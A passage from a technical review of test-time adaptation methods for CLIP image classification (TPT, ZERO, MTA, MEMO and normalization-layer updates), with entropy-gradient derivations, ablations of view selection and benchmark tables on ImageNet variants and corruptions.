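The effect of the gradient step on the averaged prediction follows from the derivative of the entropy. As before, $z_{jc}$ is the score that view $j$ gives class $c$ (for CLIP, the similarity divided by $\tau$), and $p_{jc}$ is the resulting probability. The entropy $H(\bar p)$ changes with each averaged probability at the rate

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \bar p_k} = -(\log \bar p_k + 1).$$

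Changing $z_{jc}$ affects only view $j$, which has a weight of $1/B$ in the average. Within that view, raising the score for $c$ raises the probability of $c$ and lowers the others:

$$\frac{\partial p_{jk}}{\partial z_{jc}} = p_{jk}\,(\delta_{kc} - p_{jc}),$$

where $\delta_{kc}$ is 1 if $k$ and $c$ are the same class and 0 otherwise. The chain rule combines the two and gives the formula from the MEMO section:

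$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_{jc}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_k (\log\bar p_k+1)\,p_{jk}(\delta_{kc}-p_{jc}) = -\frac{1}{B}\,p_{jc}\Big(\log\bar p_c-\sum_k p_{jk}\log\bar p_k\Big).$$

The ones cancel because each view's probabilities sum to 1. Sukumar and Thayasiyam also write the result as a sum over pairs of classes:

$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_{jc}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_k p_{jc}\,p_{jk}\log\frac{\bar p_c}{\bar p_k}.$$

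Each term pushes the score for $c$ up if $c$ ranks above $k$ in the average, and down if it ranks below. No term is negative for the class ranked first in the average, so gradient descent never pushes that class's score down, even in a view where another class scores higher.

The table uses the three-view example from the opening section, where B has the highest average. It shows the push on each score, which is the derivative with its sign reversed.

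| | View prefers | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | A | −0.024 | +0.051 | −0.026 |
| View 2 | A | +0.003 | +0.067 | −0.071 |
| View 3 | B | −0.011 | +0.041 | −0.030 |

B gets the largest push in all three views, including the two where A scores highest. Adding these pushes to the scores raises B's averaged probability from 0.567 to 0.582 and lowers A's from 0.350 to 0.341, so the step widens B's lead.

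TPT cannot move each score separately, because all the views and classes share one template. When Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured 96 scores after a TPT step, only 61.5% had moved in the direction of the push, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The gradient is also weak for very confident views, which are the ones TPT's filter keeps.

### The proposition and how often it holds

Farina and colleagues stated the conditions under which the leading class stays the same. Let $\hat c$ be the class that leads the averaged prediction before the update, and let $\delta_i$ be the probability that view $i$ gives $\hat c$ before the update minus the probability it gives $\hat c$ afterward. Their proposition says that $\hat c$ still leads after the update if two conditions hold:

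1. The update minimizes the entropy of the averaged prediction.
2. The initial averaged probability of $\hat c$ is greater than its average loss, $\bar p(\hat c) > \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i$, where $N$ is the number of views.

In the proof, the first condition means that the entropy reaches zero, so one class ends up with all the probability. The second means that $\hat c$ ends up with some probability, so $\hat c$ must be that class.

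The second condition is easily met, because a softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly zero. The first is much harder to meet, because a single small step doesn't bring the entropy to zero. When it isn't met, the conclusion can fail. For example, an update could change an average of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21 to 0.39, 0.45 and 0.16. The entropy falls from 1.06 to 1.02 nats and the first class loses only 0.01, but the second class now leads. Farina and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not always hold, so the conclusion about TPT rests mainly on how often the leading class changed in practice.

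To find out, they computed the averaged prediction over the filtered views before and after TPT's step. The leading class stayed the same for the following shares of images:

| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95.7% | 95.6% | 94.9% | 96.8% | 91.2% |

The leading class changed more often when the initial average prediction was uncertain. But even among the 10% of ImageNet images with the highest initial entropy, it stayed the same more than 82% of the time.

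The gradient step can raise or lower the accuracy of the averaged prediction by no more than the share of images whose leading class it changes, which was about 4.5% on ImageNet-A. The net effect is smaller if some changes correct errors and others introduce them. Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured the effect stage by stage and found it close to zero.

### Why ZERO takes a vote instead of an average

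If the step leaves the averaged prediction nearly unchanged, the next question is whether the views give a better answer than the original image. Farina and colleagues argue that they should, using the theory of majority votes. Suppose there are two classes and each of $N$ views is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others. For an odd $N$, the majority is wrong with probability

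$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\epsilon^k(1-\epsilon)^{N-k}.$$

If each of five views has a 40% error rate, the majority is wrong 32% of the time. This error rate falls further with more views, as long as each view is right more than half the time.

Views of one image are not independent, though, as Farina and colleagues acknowledge. The views overlap, and something that makes the object hard to recognize in one crop often does so in others. Their experimental check doesn't resolve this problem, because it combined predictions for different photographs with the same label. Mistakes on different photographs have less in common than mistakes on crops of the same one, so combining predictions across photographs should help more.

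Farina and colleagues vote rather than average because CLIP is overconfident on augmented views. They measured this by comparing expected calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on the original images and on the six most confident of 64 views of each.

| Calibration error (%) | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
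| Original images | 1.9 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Confident views | 13.2 | 22.2 | 15.4 | 9.6 | 20.2 |

The error rose on every set because confidence exceeded accuracy. Accuracy on the views was about the same as on the original images, or better. Farina and colleagues therefore keep each view's predicted class and ignore the confidence. Part of the overconfidence may come from the filter rather than the cropping, since selecting the most confident predictions also selects overconfident ones.

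### ZERO step by step

ZERO sets the softmax temperature to zero, hence its name. In the lighthouse example, lowering the temperature from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the probability of the lighthouse from 88% to almost exactly 100%. In the limit of zero, each view puts all its probability on its top class, so averaging the views amounts to counting votes. The full procedure is:

1. Make 63 random crops and flips, and add the original image.
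2. Run the image encoder on all 64 views and compare the results with the class embeddings, which can be computed in advance.
3. Keep the views with the lowest entropy at the normal temperature. The default is 30%, or about 19 views.
4. Set the temperature to zero, so that each remaining view casts one vote.
5. Choose the class with the most votes.

If two classes tie, ZERO goes through the discarded views from most to least confident until one breaks the tie. Farina and colleagues tried six other tie-breaking rules and found no consistent difference.

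The number of views kept can change the answer. In the three-view example, keeping only the most confident view gives B. Keeping two gives one vote each for A and B, and the third view breaks the tie in favor of A. Keeping all three also gives A, although the averaged prediction favors B. The invariance argument supports answering from the average, but a vote can give a different answer, so ZERO also depends on the argument about overconfidence.

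ZERO is closer to prediction averaging with a filter than to test-time adaptation, the term Farina and colleagues use for it, because it changes neither the model nor its statistics and carries nothing over between images. *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same vote among low-entropy views to pick a few candidate classes, then calibrates the choice between them. If there is only one candidate, the vote alone decides the prediction.

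### Accuracy and cost compared with TPT

The main comparison uses CLIP with a mid-sized vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The table gives percent accuracy, with ZERO run with its default filter and with TPT's stricter one.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 66.7 | 47.9 | 60.9 | 74.0 | 46.1 | 59.1 |
| TPT | 69.0 | 54.8 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 47.9 | 62.4 |
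| ZERO, 30% of views | 69.3 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 77.2 | 48.4 | 63.7 |
| ZERO, 10% of views | 69.1 | 61.4 | 64.1 | 77.3 | 48.3 | 64.0 |

ZERO beats TPT on all five sets, but about three-quarters of its average lead at the default setting comes from ImageNet-A. On the other four sets it leads by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Zooming in also helped other networks most on ImageNet-A, so predictions from crops have an advantage there over predictions from the original image.

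The pattern was similar for a CLIP model with the same architecture but trained on a public collection of about two billion captioned images. ZERO scored 48.7% on ImageNet-A and averaged 64.0% over the five sets, compared with 41.9% and 62.3% for TPT. ZERO can also combine several text templates, which raised its average with the original model to 66.1%. TPT tunes a single template and can't easily do this.

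On ten specialized datasets, covering subjects such as flowers, cars and satellite images, TPT averaged slightly higher than ZERO, 64.8% against 64.2%. The difference is due to EuroSAT, the satellite image dataset, where TPT scored 42.9% and ZERO 34.3%. On the other nine, ZERO averaged 0.3 points higher.

TPT takes a gradient step and then predicts from the original image, while ZERO skips the step and predicts by a vote over the views. These comparisons of their accuracy therefore don't isolate the effect of the gradient step.

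The difference in time and memory is clearer. On ImageNet, TPT took 0.57 seconds per image and 17.7 GB of graphics memory, while ZERO took 0.06 seconds and 1.4 GB on the same hardware. A new template changes the embedding of every class, so TPT has to run the text encoder on all 1,000 class names for each image and then compute gradients through it. ZERO computes the class embeddings once, so its advantage should be smaller with fewer classes. It still has to run the image encoder on 64 views of each image, while the unadapted model runs it once.

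TPT is still a strong baseline. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) compared 15 adaptation methods for models like CLIP on 15 datasets and found only limited gains over the field's pioneering work. It also found that higher accuracy often came with less trustworthy predictions.

### When the views are harder than the image

Voting can only help if CLIP recognizes the views about as well as the original images. On EuroSAT, its accuracy fell from 42.0% on the originals to 35.2% on the filtered views. In one example, the three most confident views of a forest were nearly alike, and CLIP labeled all of them "highway or road" with about 75% confidence. The filter keeps such views because it selects for high confidence.

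Farina and colleagues also found this relation across the other nine specialized datasets. ZERO helped less when CLIP lost more accuracy on the views, with a rank correlation of −0.95. On pet breeds, for example, CLIP was 2.1 points less accurate on the views than on the originals, and ZERO, set to keep 10% of the views, lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. On pictures of human actions, CLIP was 0.5 points more accurate on the views, and ZERO raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

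They suggest that zooming in helps when it reveals a detail such as a car's logo, and hurts when it cuts off part of the object, such as a flower's stem. Measuring the loss requires labels, so a user with only unlabeled images can't check in advance whether voting will help.

### MTA: searching for the densest group of views

Averaging can also happen before classification, on the image embeddings, but a few crops of the background can pull the mean away from the object. Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models*, therefore replace the mean with the point where the views' embeddings are densest. Their method, MTA, extends MeanShift, a standard algorithm for finding such points, by giving each view a weight that measures how well it fits with the others.

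Let $f_p$ be the embedding of view $p$, $m$ the point that MTA is looking for, and $y_p$ the weights, which sum to 1. MTA starts with $m$ at the embedding of the original image and alternates between two updates:

$$y_p \propto \exp\!\Big(\frac{K(f_p-m)+\lambda\sum_q w_{pq}\,y_q}{\lambda_y}\Big), \qquad m = \frac{\sum_p y_p\,K(f_p-m)\,f_p}{\sum_p y_p\,K(f_p-m)}.$$

The function $K$ is large when a view is close to $m$. The affinity $w_{pq}$ is the sum over classes of the product of the two views' probabilities, so it is high when both are confident of the same class. The first update gives more weight to views that are near $m$ or agree with other highly weighted views. The second moves $m$ to a weighted mean of the embeddings. Once the weights and $m$ settle, MTA predicts the class by comparing $m$ with the class embeddings. Zanella and Ben Ayed use $\lambda=4$ and $\lambda_y=0.2$ for all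 datasets.

They present MTA as an alternative to a fixed confidence threshold, but its weights still favor confident views. In the three-view example, suppose all three embeddings are equally close to $m$ and start with equal weights. The first update then gives 14% of the weight to view 1, 7% to view 2 and 79% to view 3, the most confident view.

MTA averaged 63.2% on the five ImageNet sets with CLIP ViT-B/16, compared with 62.4% for TPT and 63.7% for ZERO at its default setting. On ImageNet-A it reached 57.4%, between TPT and ZERO. On the ten specialized datasets it scored 64.6%, about the same as TPT, and like ZERO it lost accuracy on EuroSAT. MTA ran nearly three times as fast as TPT. It needs only the final embeddings, so it would also work with a model available only through an online service.

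Most of MTA's benefit comes from weighting the views. With equal weights, its search for the densest point averaged 59.9% accuracy over the 15 datasets, below the unadapted model's 62.1%. Keeping only the most confident tenth of the views raised this to 63.3%, and MTA's own weights raised it to 64.1%. This fits Shu and colleagues' result that plain averaging over the views lowered CLIP's accuracy.

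### What the argument leaves open

The invariance result concerns the averaged prediction over the views, but TPT and MEMO use the updated model to predict from the original image. On ImageNet-A, the gradient step raised the accuracy of that prediction by 6.9 points for CLIP ViT-B/16. Much of this gain could come from moving the prediction for the original image toward what the confident views already predict, which ZERO takes directly from the views. Shu and colleagues gained only about 0.4 points from a second step and almost nothing from further ones, and Huang and colleagues also found diminishing returns with up to 20 steps.

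Farina and colleagues' conclusion that TPT can't beat the averaged prediction also requires the average to be at least as accurate as the adapted model on the original image. Their argument about majority votes supports this only if the views are nearly independent and no harder to classify than the original. The assumption fails for ZERO's vote on EuroSAT, where TPT scored 8.5 points higher.

MEMO beats plain averaging on ImageNet-C, but that experiment used AugMix views, no confidence filter, and networks other than CLIP. It therefore doesn't show how well ZERO would do on corrupted images. Finding that out requires testing ZERO with CLIP on those images.

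## Measuring view selection, averaging and the gradient step separately

Comparing TPT with ZERO can't isolate the effect of the gradient step, because the two also differ in how they reach the final prediction. In a paper for a NeurIPS 2026 workshop, Sukumar and Thayasiyam separately tested each part of the procedure that these methods share. Choosing which views to keep produced almost all of the gain, and the gradient step didn't improve the averaged prediction. But TPT and MEMO don't answer from the averaged prediction, so this result alone doesn't show that their gradient step is useless.

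### One stage at a time

The audit divides the procedure into three stages. Selection decides which of 64 crops and flips to keep, aggregation combines their predictions, and the gradient step changes the text prompt. Sukumar and Thayasiyam varied one stage while holding the other two fixed. They computed the embeddings of all views once and reused them in every comparison, so differences between versions could not come from the random choice of crops. The embeddings remain valid because TPT changes only the prompt, which doesn't affect them.

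On ImageNet-A, view selection raised accuracy by 18.94 percentage points and aggregation by 2.13, while the gradient step lowered it by 0.03. There was no significant difference between taking the step and making no update in a paired test, which counts only the images that two versions classify differently. Farina and colleagues found that the step does change the top predicted class on a few images, so its corrections and new errors apparently cancel out.

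The comparisons of selection rules used 2,000 images per dataset, enough to detect differences of about half a point. Sukumar and Thayasiyam rebuilt the procedure that TPT and ZERO share instead of running the published code, so their results apply to those methods only as far as the reconstruction matches that code.

How much view selection matters depends on where the final prediction comes from. When Huang and colleagues used all 64 views in TPT instead of the most confident tenth, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell only from 52.0% to 49.1%. TPT classifies the original image, so a bad crop can affect the prediction only through the gradient, whereas averaging over views includes the bad crop's prediction directly.

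ImageNet-A is also the test set on which crops help most, so the 18.94 points should not be taken as typical. Averaging the views selected by entropy gave 59.6% accuracy there, almost 12 points above the unadapted model, but 68.5% on ordinary ImageNet, where the gain was less than two points.

### Why the step barely changes the average

TPT's filter keeps confident views, whose gradients are weak, and most of the differences among these views disappear before they reach the prompt. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix of pushes on the scores, with a row for each view and a column for each class, and let $V$ hold the view embeddings. The views affect the prompt's gradient only through

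$$\Psi = \Phi^{\top}V,$$

which adds up the view embeddings for each class, weighted by their pushes. To estimate how many directions $\Psi$ effectively has, Sukumar and Thayasiyam computed $(\sum_i\sigma_i)^2/\sum_i\sigma_i^2$ from its singular values $\sigma_i$. This equals 1 when there is a single direction, and the median over 600 ImageNet-A images was 1.08.

AdamW then discards most of what remains, because its first step moves all 2,048 numbers in the prompt by nearly the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.005, the step has a length of $0.005\sqrt{2048}\approx 0.226$ whether the model was certain or undecided, which is about a quarter of the length of a token embedding. The cosine between this step and the direction of steepest descent in entropy was only 0.028, so the two were almost at right angles.

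### Lower entropy without more agreement

Shu and colleagues intended TPT to make the model's predictions consistent across views. But the entropy of the average prediction depends only on that average, which can be the same whether or not the views agree. With four classes, the average is 25% per class if four views disagree completely, each certain of a different class, or if they agree perfectly, each giving every class 25%.

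A step can therefore lower this entropy by making each view more confident in its own answer. This happened in Sukumar and Thayasiyam's counterexample, where the mean entropy of the views fell by more than their disagreement rose.

They also derived when the objective pushes a class up in a given view $j$. It does so exactly when

$$\bar p_c > \exp\Big(\sum_k p_{jk}\log\bar p_k\Big).$$

The right-hand side is a geometric mean of the averaged probabilities, weighted by the view's own probabilities. In the running three-view example, view 2 gives A 0.45, B 0.40 and C 0.15, and the averaged probabilities are 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08. The right-hand side is then 0.342, which is the threshold for this view. A's average of 0.35 is just above it, so the objective pushes A up in a view where A is already the most probable class, even though B has the highest average. The objective also pushes B up and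 C down.

### MEMO's step and the choice of final prediction

Sukumar and Thayasiyam ran a similar test on MEMO, which keeps all the views and updates the model's weights instead of a prompt. They tried two groups of parameters and nine learning rates spanning four orders of magnitude. The update did not improve the averaged prediction in any of 54 configurations, though these two factors give only 18 combinations and they do not name the third. Random changes to the answers should have improved some configurations by luck, so the update probably left most answers unchanged or made them slightly worse.

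This seems to contradict the gains that Zhang and colleagues reported for MEMO. Some of those gains came from corrected normalization statistics. But MEMO also helped in two networks without that correction, the ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10-C and the Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt-101 on ImageNet-A. The conflict disappears once one considers which prediction each study measured. Zhang and colleagues measured the prediction for the original image, and the audit measured the average over the views. For the ResNeXt-101 on ImageNet-A, the published errors fill three of the four possible cells:

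| Final prediction from | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| The original image | 54.9% | 43.2% |
| The average over views | 49.1% | Not reported |

If the audit's result holds for this network, the missing error is 49.1% or higher. The gradient step would then have made the model's prediction on the original image more accurate than the averaged prediction, whether the averaging was done before or after the step. Leaving the step out would raise the error by about six percentage points.

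Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that TPT's gradient step may only transfer to the original image what the augmented views already provide. On ImageNet-A, they raised accuracy from 47.9% to 52.0% with one TPT step and to 56.1% with 20 steps, which took 15 times as long as one. ZERO's vote over the same kind of views also reached 56.1%, without any gradient steps. TPT thus leveled off at almost exactly the vote's accuracy, though this is one dataset and the match could be a coincidence.

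Settling this would require measuring all four cells with the same model, images, views and normalization statistics. The comparison should include a filtered vote taken before the gradient step, because it is the strongest alternative that needs no gradient. If that vote were as accurate as the adapted model's prediction on the original image, the step would be unnecessary.

The experiment should include ImageNet-C, because none of the audit's 15 datasets contains artificially corrupted images and MEMO had its largest lead over averaging on ImageNet-C. Sukumar and Thayasiyam recommend deleting the gradient computation, but their evidence supports this only for methods that predict from the views, and not yet for MEMO on corrupted images.

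### Errors that a better choice of views could fix

If selection produces most of the gain, a better selection rule might produce more. Sukumar and Thayasiyam call an error reducible if the averaged prediction is wrong but at least one of the 64 views gives the correct class. Between 49% and 73% of errors were reducible. To measure how much accuracy better selection could recover from these errors, they used an oracle that keeps the same number of views but chooses them using the correct label.

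| Test set | CLIP image encoder | Accuracy (%) | With the oracle (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | ViT-B/16 | 77.8 | 90.2 | 12.4 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 69.6 | 85.6 | 16.0 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 59.8 | 78.0 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet-A | ViT-B/16 | 61.5 | 83.4 | 21.8 |
| ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 | 32.4 | 59.2 | 26.8 |

No real method could close the whole gap to the oracle, because some views produce the right prediction by luck. If a model guessed at random among ImageNet-A's 200 classes, 64 independent guesses would include the correct class 27% of the time. Views of the same image are far from independent, so luck should contribute less than this, but every lucky view still counts as a useful one in the oracle's score.

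### How well entropy picks the correct views

A view score should rank the correct views of an image above the incorrect ones. The audit measures this with the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen correct view gets a better score than a randomly chosen incorrect view. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. Unlike the accuracy of a complete method, the AUC does not depend on how many views the method keeps or how it combines them.

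A low AUC on reducible errors could be an artifact of how the images are selected. Confident views tend to agree, so selecting images on which the average is wrong could also select those on which the confident views happen to be wrong together. As a control, Sukumar and Thayasiyam split each image's 64 views at random into two halves. They used one half to decide whether the image counted as a reducible error and computed the AUC only on the other. The table gives means over six datasets.

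| Score and images | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, all images | 0.788 | 0.738 |
| Entropy, reducible errors, no split | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Entropy, reducible errors, split halves | 0.503 | 0.501 |
| Image-embedding statistics, reducible errors | 0.454 | 0.468 |

Entropy ranks views well overall but no better than chance on reducible errors, with or without the split. Selecting views by entropy still helped slightly on these errors. On the held-out halves, it gave the correct class for 20.15% of these images, compared with 17.17% for random selection and 84.03% for the oracle. Accuracy is above zero because the held-out half can be right where the other half was wrong. Entropy recovered 2.98 of a possible 66.86 points, or about 4.5%.

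The split removes only the effect of which crops happened to be drawn, since both halves are crops of the same photograph. Suppose wide crops of a lighthouse give "lighthouse" with 60% confidence, while close crops of the keeper's house give "boathouse" with 90%. Each half will probably contain both kinds of crop, so the average will be wrong in one half and selecting by entropy will favor the wrong views in the other. A photograph whose most confident crops are correct usually isn't an error and so isn't in the group. Some of the drop from 0.788 to 0.503 therefore comes from studying only the errors of a method that relies on confidence. In practice, entropy still doesn't identify the correct views on the images where a better choice would help.

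The embedding statistics measure how typical a view is of the image's other views and how similar it is to the unaltered image. Their AUC is below 0.5, so on reducible errors the less typical views are slightly more likely to be correct. This might be evidence against MTA, Zanella and Ben Ayed's method, which gives more weight to views in dense regions, but Sukumar and Thayasiyam did not run MTA and call it the first baseline they would add. Atypical views are also not reliable in general. An oracle that could choose only among views disagreeing with the average reached 55.67%, while one given a random half of all the views reached 59.73%.

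Entropy also doesn't depend on which class a view favors. A view that gives 85% to "forest" has the same entropy as one that gives 85% to "highway or road", if the remaining probabilities are the same. A score that took the class into account could learn to give less weight to views that favor "highway or road", which CLIP predicts confidently but wrongly on EuroSAT's forest crops.

To estimate how much this information helps, Sukumar and Thayasiyam trained the same regression model twice to predict the probability each view gives the correct class. One version received the view's class probabilities sorted by size, and the other received them in a fixed class order. Selecting views with the class-ordered version gave higher accuracy than the sorted version in all 40 combinations of eight datasets and five encoders, by 8.60 points on average. The average gain was 3.3 points on ImageNetV2,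 which has 1,000 classes, and 19.3 on UCF101, which has 101 human-action classes. Both versions learned from correct labels, so the experiment shows that the information is useful but not that a method without labels could extract it.

### Selecting views by crop area

A program that crops an image knows how much of the image each crop contains, and this doesn't depend on the model's prediction. Sukumar and Thayasiyam ranked each image's views by crop area as well as by entropy, and kept the $m$ views with the best combined rank,

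$$(1-\omega)\,r^{\text{entropy}} + \omega\,r^{\text{area}}.$$

With $\omega=0$ this is ordinary entropy selection, and a larger $\omega$ favors larger crops. They used labels to choose $\omega$ and $m$ on four-fifths of each dataset and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts. The table below shows percent accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/16. It includes Tsallis entropy, $(1-\sum_c p_c^q)/(q-1)$, with $q=0.5$, which gives small probabilities more influence than ordinary entropy does.

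| Test set | Entropy | Tsallis entropy | Entropy and crop area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.5 | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 59.6 | 60.8 | 59.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.3 | 77.8 | 78.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.4 | 47.0 | 47.8 |
| Pet breeds | 86.0 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| EuroSAT | 39.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 |
| Textures (DTD) | 45.9 | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Mean of 15 datasets | 63.2 | 63.6 | 64.2 |

Adding crop area to entropy improved results on 14 of the 15 datasets, with statistical significance on seven, and worsened them only on DTD. Compared with Tsallis entropy, it did better on 11, tied on one and did worse on three. The gains are not additive, however. When Sukumar and Thayasiyam combined crop area with Tsallis entropy, they gained 1.11 points instead of the 1.81 they had predicted. In a stricter test of eight configurations, the combination never beat the better of the two used alone.

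They cannot explain why crop area helps. They had expected it to matter for objects that fill the frame but not for textures or satellite images, yet EuroSAT improved most, and DTD improved by 1.36 points with the ResNet-50 encoder. The amount of enlargement each crop needed did not reliably predict the gains either.

Farina and colleagues had found that CLIP classified confident crops less accurately than whole images on EuroSAT and pet breeds, the two datasets that gained most. Selection with crop area raises accuracy on both to about the level of the unadapted model, which scored 42.0% on EuroSAT and 88.2% on pet breeds in their tests. Larger crops may help on these datasets mainly by avoiding the harm small crops cause. That can't be the whole explanation, because on ImageNet-R entropy selection already beat the unadapted model and crop area still added 1.4 points.

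The gains were larger on datasets where crop area had a higher AUC on reducible errors, with a rank correlation of 0.949 across the 15 datasets. The correlation was still 0.881 when Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured the AUC and the gain on different images. They describe this as a way to predict without labels where crop area will help, but computing the AUC requires labels to determine which views are correct.

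Part of the improvement may come from the number of views kept. The crop-area method could choose $m$ for each dataset, while the entropy baseline used its published setting everywhere. This concern is more serious because the average AUC of crop area on reducible errors was only 0.510, barely above chance. Tuning $m$ in the same way with $\omega$ fixed at zero would show how much of the one-point average gain comes from crop area.

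## CLIP on natural shifts and on corruptions: more than twenty methods compared

Farina and colleagues tested ZERO on fifteen datasets, none of them artificially corrupted. Huang and colleagues included corrupted images in TTABC, a benchmark that runs more than twenty CLIP methods in one codebase. ZERO raised accuracy on artistic renditions and lowered it on corrupted images, much as plain averaging had with a ResNet-50. The methods that did best on corrupted images update the encoder's normalization layers.

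The table gives percent accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/16, with ImageNet-C at its highest severity. Methods that need augmented views used AugMix to make 64.

| Method | What changes | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | – | 73.98 | 25.51 |
| ZERO | Nothing | 76.67 | 22.95 |
| MTA | Nothing | 76.88 | 25.42 |
| TPT | Text prompt | 76.52 | 25.55 |
| TPS | Text embedding of each class | 79.30 | 27.43 |
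| TDA | Memory of past images | 75.06 | 27.86 |
| ECALP | Memory of past images | 77.69 | 29.76 |
| BATCLIP | Normalization layers of both encoders | 75.99 | 30.91 |

On ImageNet-R, ZERO gains 2.7 points from pooling the views and MTA gains 2.9. On ImageNet-C, ZERO loses 2.6 points and MTA loses 0.1. These results only partly resemble the ResNet-50 results, because ZERO filters the views and takes a vote instead of averaging them.

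### Gains on natural shifts

TPS leads on ImageNet-R partly because it starts from better text. It learns a small shift for each class embedding, but builds the initial embeddings from many templates and descriptions written by GPT-4, while TPT starts from a single template. In *A Lost Opportunity for Vision-Language Models*, Döbler, Marsden and colleagues (2024) found that averaging the class embeddings over a set of hand-written templates, without any adaptation, raised accuracy from 74.0% to 77.5% on ImageNet-R and from 24.5% to 26.2% on ImageNet-C.

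*The Illusion of Progress?* uses the same single template for every method in its main comparison. With that template, TPS scores 77.0% on ImageNet-R, about the same as TPT's 77.1%, and ECALP, which had several templates in TTABC, drops to 75.8%. Averaged over the five ImageNet test sets without artificial corruptions, TPT scores 62.4% and the best later method scores 64.0%, so later methods improve on TPT by at most about 1.5 points in this comparison.

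Huang and colleagues also varied the settings of TPT and TPS one at a time on ImageNet-A, where the unadapted model scores 47.9%:

| Views used and gradient steps | TPT | TPS |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 views, one step | 49.07 | 50.75 |
| Most confident half, one step | 50.24 | 54.51 |
| Most confident tenth, one step | 52.03 | 58.47 |
| Most confident tenth, 20 steps | 56.11 | 59.21 |

Making more views raised accuracy by 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS. Filtering views by their highest class probability instead of by entropy lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points for TPT and 1.6 for TPS. The choice of learning rate changed accuracy by up to 5.3 points for TPT and 7.1 for TPS.

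Huang and colleagues conclude that the views and their selection matter more than optimization. The TPS results fit this conclusion, with a gain of 7.7 points from the filter and 0.7 from 19 further optimization steps. The TPT results fit it less well, since the filter adds 3.0 points and the further steps add 4.1. These figures come from ImageNet-A, where close crops often show the object better, so they may not apply to corrupted images.

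Higher accuracy also came with worse calibration. For CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, *The Illusion of Progress?* reports an average calibration error of 6.1% on the five ImageNet sets before adaptation. It rises to 16.4% with TPT, 21.0% with MTA, 36.5% with TPS and 53.0% with ECALP. C-TPT, a version of TPT designed to limit calibration error, keeps it to 12.0% but is a point less accurate.

Overconfidence doesn't require a weight update, since MTA is overconfident even though it leaves the model unchanged. The comparison includes no corrupted images, and it leaves out ZERO because ZERO's votes don't provide a confidence estimate.

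### Corruption by corruption

The ImageNet-C averages hide opposite effects on different families of corruptions. The next table gives mean accuracy for each family, calculated from the scores Huang and colleagues list for the 15 corruptions.

| Method | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 13.6 | 21.8 | 39.3 | 24.3 |
| ZERO | 4.0 | 18.8 | 37.9 | 26.3 |
| TPT | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.5 | 26.0 |
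| BATCLIP | 20.4 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 32.1 |

Noise accounts for three-quarters of ZERO's total loss. On Gaussian noise, its accuracy falls from 13.3% to 3.8%. TPT improves on all twelve corruptions other than noise, by 1.1 points on average, but loses 4.2 points on noise, which cancels the gain.

ZERO does raise accuracy under severe contrast loss, from 17.1% to 23.5%. Averaging also helped the ResNet-50 on that corruption. The two models' results differ on noise, since averaging over AugMix views lowered the ResNet-50's error when the noise was severe. ZERO's confidence filter may explain the difference. If noise biases CLIP toward a few classes, the most confident views could be the most biased ones, and the filter would keep them.

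Plain averaging over all the views with CLIP on ImageNet-C would test this explanation, but TTABC doesn't report it. The closest result is from Döbler and colleagues, whose method, VTE, also filters the views. It averages the image embeddings of the most confident tenth of 64 views and compares the average with class embeddings averaged over templates. The table gives percent error, and both methods use the same templates.

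| CLIP model | Method | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Unadapted | 22.5 | 73.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | VTE | 19.6 | 74.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | Unadapted | 12.2 | 58.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | VTE | 10.3 | 59.5 |

VTE doesn't use voting, so voting alone can't explain the contrast between renditions and corruptions. The filter and the views themselves remain possible causes.

In *CAMA*, Kang and Guo (2026) report 25.6% accuracy for VTE on ImageNet-C, against 24.5% for the unadapted model. The templates may explain this gain, since Kang and Guo ran VTE with its published settings, which include them, and the templates alone gave 26.2% in Döbler and colleagues' test. Even with the templates, VTE lowered accuracy on noise from 11.9% to 10.2%.

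The same method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C's noise from 44.7% to 51.0%. With ten classes, CLIP is right far more often to begin with, so the views it is confident about are probably more reliable. The templates may also have contributed to the gain.

### Updating the normalization layers

CLIP's vision transformers have no stored batch statistics for Tent to replace, so Tent only takes its gradient step on the normalization scales and shifts. In TTABC, this raises accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.5% to 26.9%.

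Three methods build on this step:

- SAR skips images with high entropy and looks for parameters at which the entropy stays low even if they change slightly, so that a few noisy gradients do less damage. It scores 31.6%.
- DeYO also scrambles patches of each image and checks how far the probability of the predicted class falls. A large fall suggests that the prediction depended on the object's shape, and DeYO updates mainly on such images. It scores 35.0%.
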